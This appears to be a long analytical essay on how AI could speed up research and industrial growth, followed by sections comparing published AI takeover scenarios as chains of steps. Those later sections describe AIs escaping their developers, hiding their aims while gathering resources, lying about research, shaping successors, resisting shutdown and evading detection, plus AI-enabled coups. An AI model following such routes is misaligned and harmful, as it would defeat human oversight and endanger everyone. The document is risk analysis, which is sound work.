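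Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. In the earlier example, research can become at most five times as fast while people do 20% of the work. If their share falls to 10% and then to 5%, the limit rises to 10 and then to 20 times. The speedup then depends on how quickly AI learns new tasks rather than on how fast it does the old ones. This argument applies to tasks that people do because AI can't yet do them, but an experiment that occupies 10,000 chips for a month still needs those chips however clever the researcher is. A cleverer researcher might at best find a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

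*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this distinction in its model. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Many other models include only efficiency and treat better software as more identical researchers, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If this is wrong, running more copies of a mediocre AI researcher won't start an intelligence explosion, but a more capable researcher could contribute more than such models suggest.

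Data could also limit the software loop. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most progress attributed to algorithms has come from better data. Companies can gain only once from filtering their existing text well, but AI may be able to keep producing new training exercises. This is easiest where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. The loop could therefore accelerate in these subjects without much progress in work that is harder to judge, and it might do little to help a company earn money or build factories.

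More chips would relieve the shortage of experiments, and both revenue and the chip loops could supply them. But the software loop is attractive because it avoids the delays of getting new hardware, and needing more chips would bring those delays back. If software research stalls without more experiments, its pace depends on the many months needed to produce better chips or the years needed to build new factories, rather than the three months needed to train a model.

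## From AI labour to robots and factories

AI systems can design robots and factories, but at first human workers would have to build the robots. Those robots could then build factories that make more robots and, eventually, the chips that run more AI labour. This loop has more steps than any of the earlier ones, and most involve mining, melting or moving heavy materials.

### Hanson's 1998 model

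The economist Robin Hanson asked what would happen to growth if investors could buy workers as easily as they buy machines. He announced his answer in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), and *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* contains the full model. Output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ,

where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. Labour can come from people or from machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents are elasticities. Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, so 1% more labour raises output by 0.25%.

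While intelligent machines are too expensive to buy, labour grows only as fast as the population, and the economy doubles every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough, investors keep adding machine workers for as long as they pay, and the growth rate becomes

(a + (α + γ) × p) ÷ (1 − α − β − γ),

where a is the growth rate of A and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. If A grows by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years, the economy grows at 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. With exponents 20% larger, it doubles in less than six months.

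Almost all of this growth comes from cheaper computers. If their price stopped falling, the formula would give growth of 4.3% a year, the same as before the machines took over. If the price halved every four years instead of every two, the economy would double in 2.8 years. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling the number of workers and machines raises output by just 71%. Growth would therefore slow in an economy that only made more copies of what it already had. In this model, the rate at which money converts into computers largely determines how fast everything else accumulates.

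Hanson also assumes that new capital is available immediately and never wears out. Later estimates include delays and wear, but assume that doubling the number of machines doubles output.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the factories and robots can copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, very small machines build larger structures piece by piece.

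Differences between existing factories provide some evidence on the first stage. Damon Binder, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses such data in his four-part series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Within a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes about a third of the spread to management, research, computing and education, which AI could supply. Closing that part of the gap would raise average productivity by only about 12%, so most of a tenfold increase would have to come from elsewhere, such as more machines, longer operating hours and better designs. More workers could also help, and Binder thinks factories might employ more people while the boom lasted (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026).

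In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for later technologies having doubling times of a week. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, so physics allows rapid self-copying, but algae can't generate electricity or carry heavy loads. A reader of Binder's series proposes a less exotic route using smaller machines. Most industrial processes run faster on a smaller scale, and the reader estimates that machines a fifth of the usual size could double in about five weeks.

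Practice could also shorten doubling times. Under Wright's law, the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Suppose the first doubling of robots takes a year and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. After 11 doublings, or about four and a half years, the next would take a month. An AI that learned ten times as much from each robot would reach that doubling time with a tenth as many robots, a one-time saving of three or four doublings.

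### Applying von Neumann's model to the US economy

Binder derives the one-year doubling time for autonomous factories from government statistics. Input-output tables record what each of 398 US industries buys from the others, and companion tables record each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Binder adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres, and uses them to replace all human labour. He then calculates von Neumann's maximum growth rate, assuming no new technology beyond what automation requires.

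The table gives the resulting doubling times as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds one obstacle after another.

| Obstacles included so far | Factories staffed day and night | Every machine runs all the time |
|---|---|---|
| None; labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and compute | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
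| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and compute cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, the doubling time in the left column would rise only from 11 to 18 months.

An economy that can double every year won't necessarily do so in its first year, because it starts with the wrong mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output and would have to reach about 17% for the fastest growth. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double and roughly another two to double again. Starting with a much smaller investment would add surprisingly little delay. In a simpler version of the model, the economy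 doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of its output into the automated sector, and in about twelve years if they put in only 0.1%.

### How long the physical steps take

Delays matter more when growth is fast. If g is the growth rate without a delay and new capital takes time τ to start working, the actual rate r satisfies

r = g × e^(−rτ),

because the capital starting work today comes from the output of an earlier, smaller economy. The table applies this to an economy that would double in 11 months without delays, and to one whose machines are ten times as productive.

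| Delay before capital starts working | Doubling time | Doubling time with machines ten times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 months | 1 month |
| 6 months | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 2 years | 22 months | 8 months |

With a two-year delay, making machines ten times as productive speeds up growth less than threefold. Shortening the delay would then help more than improving the machines further.

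Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that Tesla took eight months from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars. They think a robot factory could take six to nine months to build in China, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing car plant in the United States takes six to ten months. Binder notes that the effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders use up materials gradually.

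Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, take about a month to produce enough to replace themselves, including everything their suppliers use. Specialised equipment can take over a year to arrive, but part of that wait is time in a queue. Large power transformers, for example, take three months to make, but buyers may wait several years for one. More factories would shorten the queue, but each transformer would still take three months.

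Mining becomes harder as the best deposits run out. Doubling the world's stock of copper would require mining about 800 million tonnes from poorer ore, as much as people have mined so far. Even so, if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment per tonne, Binder's estimate of the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 a year, because these mines are a tiny part of the economy. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a more serious limit, since quadrupling the economy with today's methods would largely exhaust it.

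Chip fabrication plants are a harder case. An advanced chip spends about 90 days in production, and the plant needs a long period of adjustment before it makes enough working chips. Suppose a plant takes three years to become productive and the economy doubles every year. Builders would have to start now on enough capacity for an economy eight times as large, and each dollar they spent would displace as much growth as eight dollars spent on equipment that worked at once. This would be manageable if chip plants were 1% of the economy's capital, but difficult if they were 10%.

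In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that chipmaking is a small enough share of capital that investors could make up for long lead times by building more plants. One commenter replies that a very complex industry may be unable to expand that quickly at any price. Another suggests that the problem may be limited to the most advanced chips, which require extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing tiny circuits with machines that are hard to produce. Chipmaking's small share of capital doesn't settle this dispute, because even a cheap input can limit the production that depends on it if nobody can make more of it.

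### Energy payback

A power source's energy payback time is how long it has to run to produce the energy used to make it. An economy that gets all its energy from sources with a payback time T can't grow faster than 1/T. Binder estimates that in an economy powered by today's large solar farms, the electricity industry would have a payback time of 1.6 years, so energy output would take at least 13 months to double. With the limits added by other industries, the whole economy would take 17 months to double.

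Energy researchers also measure how much energy a source returns over its lifetime for each unit invested. In *Energy and Growth*, Lemoine (2025) argues that only manufactured energy sources, such as solar panels, can sustain long-run growth, and only if their energy return is high enough or they are made by robots that are made using robots and energy.

A high lifetime energy return doesn't guarantee fast growth. A solar panel that takes a year to generate the energy used to make it, and lasts 25 years, returns 25 times that energy. A flimsy panel that takes two months and lasts one year returns only six times the energy used to make it, but allows growth about six times as fast. Like the actor who rents chips instead of buying them, a fast-growing economy may do better with a smaller return and a shorter delay.

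Binder takes this idea much further in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He describes a solar power system, including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, that lasts only a year but generates the energy used to build it in about ten days. After adding the factories that build it and their delays, he finds that the system could double in 16 days. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet produces on a large scale. The 16-day figure is also only the limit set by energy, and robots and chips might take longer to double because they have longer supply chains.

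### Robots today

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots manufacturers produced in 2025 and how quickly annual production was doubling.

| Type | Produced in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

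The humanoid trend starts from a very low base and may not last. Most humanoids can't yet do much useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. The trend for four-legged robots is more reliable because customers use them for inspection and security.

Some robots are already cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and basic four-legged robots cost around $1,600. Tesla hopes to sell its full-sized humanoid, Optimus, for less than $20,000. But a cheap robot is a poor investment if it is often idle or broken. A $30,000 robot that would pay for itself in six weeks of constant work would take about 14 months if it did useful work only a tenth of the time.

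Production also depends on reducers, the gear units that allow a small motor to move a heavy limb. Factories worldwide make about three million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs six, so current supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. They assume that people still run the factories.

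### The last 5%

Suppose that a robot factory makes 95% of its parts by value. The figures below are invented.

| Inputs for one robot | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Frame and casing | $9,000 | own factory |
| Motors and gears | $10,500 | own factory |
| Batteries and wiring | $6,000 | own factory |
| Sensors and other parts | $3,000 | own factory |
| Processors | $1,000 | outside supplier |
| Precision bearings | $500 | outside supplier |

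As long as suppliers can meet any order, the missing 5% is a minor expense. The factory sells one robot in 20 to pay for processors and bearings. But if suppliers can deliver processors for only 1,000 robots a month, the factory can't make more than that, however many machines it has. If processor supply grows by 10% a year, robot production will eventually grow at the same rate and take more than seven years to double.

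Suppose the factory now learns to make its own processors, but outside suppliers still provide only enough bearings for 2,000 robots a month. The factory makes more than 98% of each robot by value, yet its output only doubles before the supply of bearings limits it. Its own growth rate determines how fast it expands only once it can make, or find a substitute for, every necessary input.

Binder is more hopeful about labour because AI may learn the remaining tasks before they limit growth, which is also why Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful about research. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of people. Specialised equipment can't be reassigned like this. If a factory no longer needs a supplier's bearings, the supplier can't use its bearing machines to make processors.

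### Objections and replies

Critics of explosive growth raise a similar point about the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links restrain growth even as automation lets fast-improving machines take over more tasks. Hanson's model also includes jobs that only people can do, but if these keep labour's human share at 0.05, the doubling time rises only from 18 to 27 months. In his formula, more machines always add some output, even when human labour is scarce. If machines and people have to work in fixed proportions, growth stops when there are no more people to add. The disagreement is therefore largely about how easily one input can replace another.

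*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections, including regulation. Governments could refuse permits for factories, mines or robots. Binder replies that a ban would have to cover almost every country, because any country that allowed robots would soon become much richer than the others. But that country would need the whole supply chain. If every maker of advanced chips were in a country that supported the ban, those countries could withhold the missing 5%.

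Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* lists the objection that research may bring diminishing returns. Physical experiments could make this worse, because concrete has to harden and chipmakers have to learn to make fewer defective chips. Decades of work have hardly changed the energy efficiency of the best iron and aluminium plants, and manufacturers still make titanium by an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

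Binder replies that much faster growth would not require new science. Robots would make labour about 92% cheaper, so factories could return to older methods that used more workers and less machinery. With free labour, the methods of 1947 would allow growth more than twice as fast as those of 2017. Factories could also do without offices and use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder estimates that together such changes would reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months. Some of these changes are uncertain, and his most ambitious figures for cheaper equipment are an AI model's estimates, not based on measurements.

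Wartime production is a historical test of how fast industry can expand. During the Second World War, growth in annual US fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold a year, a doubling every eight months. Synthetic rubber production grew more than fourfold a year, though building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. More recently, US and European production of artillery shells grew by less, 1.7-fold a year, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Governments in the Second World War could also convert car factories that already had machines and trained workers. Robot makers could do the same, but once they had used those factories, further growth would depend on how quickly they could build new ones.

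## Takeover scenarios as chains of steps

In an AI takeover, AI systems, or a few people who control them, gain power that nobody else can take back. Most published takeover scenarios either avoid factories, which are slow to build and hard to hide, or leave them until late. These scenarios still consist of conversions, so we can compare them by the resources they involve, the time they take and the steps that critics doubt.

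### Five published routes

The fastest of these scenarios needs hardly any money. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an AI that thinks a million times faster than people. It designs biological materials, orders them from commercial laboratories and uses them to make a series of better tools, until it can manufacture almost anything. He guesses that this would take about a week, which the AI would experience as more than 19,000 years. Deliveries would set the pace. He adds that an AI would probably think of a better method.

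Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An AI called Sable copies itself out of the company that trained it, obtains money and chips, and recruits people. An engineered disease then leaves the survivors dependent on AI labour. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident about the outcome but offer this path only as an example.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a scenario that depends less on any particular technology. An AI first improves itself, then gathers resources in secret while appearing cooperative. It acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

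The other two scenarios rely more on existing companies and governments. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could win through numbers. On his blog, Cold Takes, he defines "defeat" as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. According to *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, he expects the servers used for training could run up to hundreds of millions of copies for a year. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and gather their resources at sites where people can't interfere.

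*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates most of its research by mid-2027 and makes progress ten times as fast. Its AI lies about research that could expose its aims, and trains its successor to share those aims. TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025) summarises the ending in which the company doesn't slow down. The US government adopts the AI throughout the military and the civil service, and the AI persuades officials to rely on it until they are unlikely to shut it down. The AI begins to mass-produce robots only after that. The scenario's timing is roughly what Kokotajlo and Lifland consider most likely, though their median dates are somewhat later.

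The table counts each change of resource as one step.

| Scenario | Resources in order | Steps | Stated time | Most disputed step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Compute, designs, ordered materials, simple tools, advanced manufacturing | 4 | About a week | Designs that work with little experimentation |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Compute, better software, secret resources, new technology, control | 4 | Not fixed | Staying secret |
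| Karnofsky, 2022 | Training chips, AI labour, money and allies, protected sites, control | 4 | Not fixed | Rapid adoption and protected sites |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Compute, research, better AI, state authority, robots, control | 5 | About three years | Tenfold faster research |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Compute, escaped copies, money and chips, human helpers, disease, control | 5 | Not fixed | A sudden jump in ability |

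The main dispute about both of Yudkowsky's scenarios is whether thought can replace experiments and equipment. Soares argues that it can in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a written exchange with Joseph Carlsmith. He thinks intelligence is the scarce input, because anyone with an internet connection can already obtain money and hire people to do physical work. He also thinks ability could jump suddenly, since 90% of a working design doesn't bring 90% of the benefit. Carlsmith replies that early aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet and took years to improve. If an AI's first inventions were equally crude, people would have more time to notice them and respond. He adds that he finds takeover stories harder to tell without new inventions and almost unlimited hacking ability.

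Any route that needs equipment is hard to keep secret. Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that research and manufacturing can require a lot of visible infrastructure. Carlsmith also thinks an AI might eventually be able to work in the open, with some people's support. The protected sites in Karnofsky's scenario would be hard to miss, and they are part of the reason *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* calls the scenario "somewhat dramatic". The tenfold speed-up in *AI 2027* raises the earlier problem that faster researchers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

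### Multiplying the steps

If a route has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole route succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for the risk that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe (one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
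|---|---|
| People can build AI that makes plans, understands power and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it won't seek power than to build AI that will but still looks attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% |
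| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises is about 5%, and it ranged from about 1% to 40% when he tried low and high values. He raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

Only the fourth and fifth premises are about AI systems gaining power. Together they have a probability of 26%, so Carlsmith considers a takeover much more likely than 5% if people build the kind of AI he describes and find it hard to make safe. The other premises mostly concern whether that situation will arise.

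Soares multiplies too, but gets 77%. His figures use Carlsmith's shorter version of the argument, which has three premises.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AI by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive | 35% | 95% |
| It disempowers humanity | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

Soares's result is about 17 times as high as Carlsmith's. His first figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's, his second 2.7 times and his third almost five times. They therefore disagree most about whether AI systems that seek power would get it. Better forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive would do little to settle this.

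### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks such calculations tend to produce probabilities that are too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

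A low forecast in August may still have been reasonable. Arbital argues that Silver's mistake was to set the probabilities for the later stages too low, because a candidate who has already won four contests is probably stronger than he first seemed. Forecasters have to estimate each stage as if they had seen all the earlier ones succeed, and few people change their minds enough when they only imagine a surprise.

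The same effect can occur in a chain of conversions. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how capable an AI is, and thinks it is equally likely to succeed at 98% of steps or at 62%. The average is 80%, and multiplying 80% by itself for ten steps gives 11%. But the chance of completing all ten is 41%, because the more capable AI would do so 82% of the time. Each success makes it more likely that the AI is the capable one, so the chance of success rises from 80% at the first step to 84% at the second and 97% at the tenth. Multiplying these rising figures also gives 41%, so multiplication is correct if the forecaster uses each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded.

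People also avoid numbers close to 0% or 100%. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance, the combined chance is about 60%, but a forecaster who cautiously says 80% for each step gets about 11%. Soares calculates that if people tend to say about 50%, three stages give 12.5% and six give about 1.5%, whatever the subject. He suspects that this explains much of Carlsmith's result. But Carlsmith's shorter argument, with half as many premises, also gives about 5%. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith had already settled on the longer version and was used to its figures.

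### Can success make the next step harder?

Early successes can also alert people, who then make later steps harder. If an AI has a 95% chance of succeeding at the first step and its chance drops by five percentage points at each later one, it has only about a 3% chance of completing ten steps. A forecaster who applied the average chance of about 73% to every step would get a similar answer, about 4%. One who looked only at the early steps would greatly overestimate the AI's chance of success.

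Much of the dispute between Carlsmith and Soares is about how people would respond to a partial success. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires damage of more than $1 trillion, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and he gives only a 40% chance that such damage leads to complete disempowerment. He thinks a failed AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans, close international cooperation and even threats to bomb large data centres.

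Soares agrees that such a disaster might change opinions, but doesn't expect one. He thinks few AI systems would be able to do that much damage but unable to win. He also doubts smaller disasters would help, because COVID-19 cost trillions of dollars and governments still did not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly convincing. He had also been considering a higher figure for his fifth premise, because AI may already be very powerful by the time there is a trillion dollars of damage. But he cites nuclear power as a counterexample, since the United States and other countries restricted it heavily after much smaller accidents.

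OpenAI showed both patterns in 2026, when it overlooked early warnings but took strong measures after the attack on Hugging Face. Both responses are weak evidence of what governments would do after a far larger disaster.

### Other ways to do the same thing

A list of steps can also lead to too low an estimate of the chance of success if it leaves out alternatives. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky compares an AI's task to breaking into a computer by combining several small weaknesses, and expects the AI to choose another path whenever one is blocked. How much alternatives help depends on where they are. The table assumes ten steps and an independent 80% chance of success for each attempt.

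| After a failed step | Chance of completing the route |
|---|---|
| The attempt ends | 11% |
| The AI can start a second complete route | 20% |
| The AI can try one other way of doing that step | 66% |
| The same, but half of all failures lead somebody to stop the AI | 28% |

A second way of doing each step helps the AI much more than a second complete route, because one failure no longer wastes the earlier successes. But the alternatives help only if the AI survives the failure, so they would make no difference if every failure led to discovery.

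Engineers analyze such combinations with fault trees, diagrams that show which events must happen together to cause a failure and which can cause it alone. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* reports that Barrett and Baum have suggested using them for AI risks. A fault tree can include the failure of safeguards as well as the actions of an AI, which makes it harder to overlook the alternatives available to either side.

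Listing alternatives can produce the opposite mistake, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. If ten routes to takeover each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65% if the routes are independent. But if all ten depend on the same breakthrough, which has a 10% chance of happening, the total can't exceed 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can make survival look unlikely, just as it can takeover. In Soares's example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that humanity might not need all three, for instance if a less competent community could still solve an easy problem.

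### When multiplication works

Multiplying probabilities works best when every step is necessary and forecasters have good evidence about each one. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a reply by the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016), compares it to estimating how many visitors to a website will become customers. People usually get a better answer by estimating each stage than by guessing the overall rate. An online shop can measure each stage using data from thousands of visitors, but there are no comparable data on attempted takeovers. Experiments with AI agents provide some evidence about individual steps, but mostly from tasks much shorter than those a takeover would require.

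Kaufman had used this method to estimate the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he knew of only one plausible route. He admitted that his first version had included too many categories of "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure. Some lists of steps do require multiplication. Carlsmith's example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you.

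The criticism about alternatives applies much more to detailed scenarios than to Carlsmith's premises, because his fifth premise covers every way AI systems could disempower humanity, whether through laboratories, money, persuasion or robots. He accepts that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his six premises were false, which makes the product of their probabilities a lower bound, but he doubts that such cases account for most of the risk. The criticism about correlated steps is more serious for him, because one unknown fact, such as how quickly AI abilities grow, could affect several premises.

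Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives a fair estimate of how likely one particular takeover story is. An AI is very unlikely to order materials and build advanced tools within a week exactly as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, because dozens of details would have to be right. This shows little about the chance of takeover by some route. A critic who finds a step that every route needs has a much stronger argument than one who finds an implausible detail in a single story. Secrecy until the AI is hard to stop is a good candidate for such a step, because while people can still switch the AI off, a takeover can succeed only if they don't notice it or don't act.

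### Starting with somebody else's resources

An AI that already has access to what it needs can avoid most of these steps. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, and one per cent of that is $56 million. An agent that started with $100 and doubled its money every 57 days would need three years to earn that much, if it could find enough customers. An AI that helped to run the company's research would only have to misuse a small share of the compute it controlled.

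A chain with fewer conversions can do better than one with more efficient conversions. Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time have a combined 59% chance of success, slightly less than a single step with a 60% chance. The single step is also faster, which leaves less time for detection. If each step takes three months and the detection hazard is 5% a month, the single step succeeds undetected 52% of the time, compared with 28% for the five-step chain.

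However, an AI with access to a company's compute does not own it, and the company can withdraw it whenever it stops trusting the AI. Some attempts to take more would also be easy to stop. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices its AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. To keep its resources after discovery, the AI would have to copy itself elsewhere or make itself too important to turn off, and either would add steps to the chain.

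In *AI 2027*, the AI uses the research it has been asked to do to shape its successor, which the company then trusts and supplies with compute as usual. Nothing has to leave the company, so this route needs no customer, supplier or bank account. To block it, the company would have to check the research itself, which is difficult if the AI understands that research better than the company's staff do.

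People could take short routes too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control superintelligent AI among the challenges governments should prepare for. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military systems. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup or develop weapons.

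A head of government already controls a budget, a police force and an army, so doesn't have to convert money into any of them. The main obstacle to seizing power is usually that many people have to help. Suppose a coup needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. If they decide independently, all 100 cooperate only 0.6% of the time. If AI does the work of 90 of them, the remaining ten all cooperate 60% of the time.

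This assumes the AI always obeys. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same decision, so 90 copies don't provide 90 independent chances of refusal. All the copies may refuse if the company has trained the model to refuse illegal orders, but perhaps none will if somebody has given it a secret loyalty.

### Does authority last without cooperation?

The main objection to the political route is that authority works only while people accept it. A leader can sign an order in a minute, but soldiers, judges, engineers and tax officials have to carry it out. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials who controlled the army and the security services attempted a coup, which collapsed within three days, partly because troops did not attack the Russian parliament building. Unlike money and chips, which stay with their owner after a public loss of confidence, authority can disappear almost at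 once.

The same objection applies to an AI that governs through human officials. Even if it persuades them one by one, they can talk to each other, and one who discovers a lie can warn the rest, so their refusals are not independent. Fear may keep everyone obedient for a while, and a few public refusals may then encourage many others.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replies that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes a future in which one to five companies each run up to a million copies of one to three leading models. About ten AI minds would then make almost all important decisions, and whoever had chosen their values would have enormous power.

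This reply holds only if AI does the physical work as well as making the decisions. A ruler without human support would still need machines that could guard buildings, repair power lines and replace broken chips. The political route therefore needs robots and factories to make its result permanent, even though they seemed unnecessary at the start. *AI 2027* follows the same order, with the AI gaining state authority first and then using it to build robots.

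The ruler remains vulnerable until the robots are built. If they take two years to build and there is a 3% chance each month that people successfully withdraw their cooperation, the ruler has a 48% chance of staying in power until the robots are ready. If they take five years, the chance is 16%.
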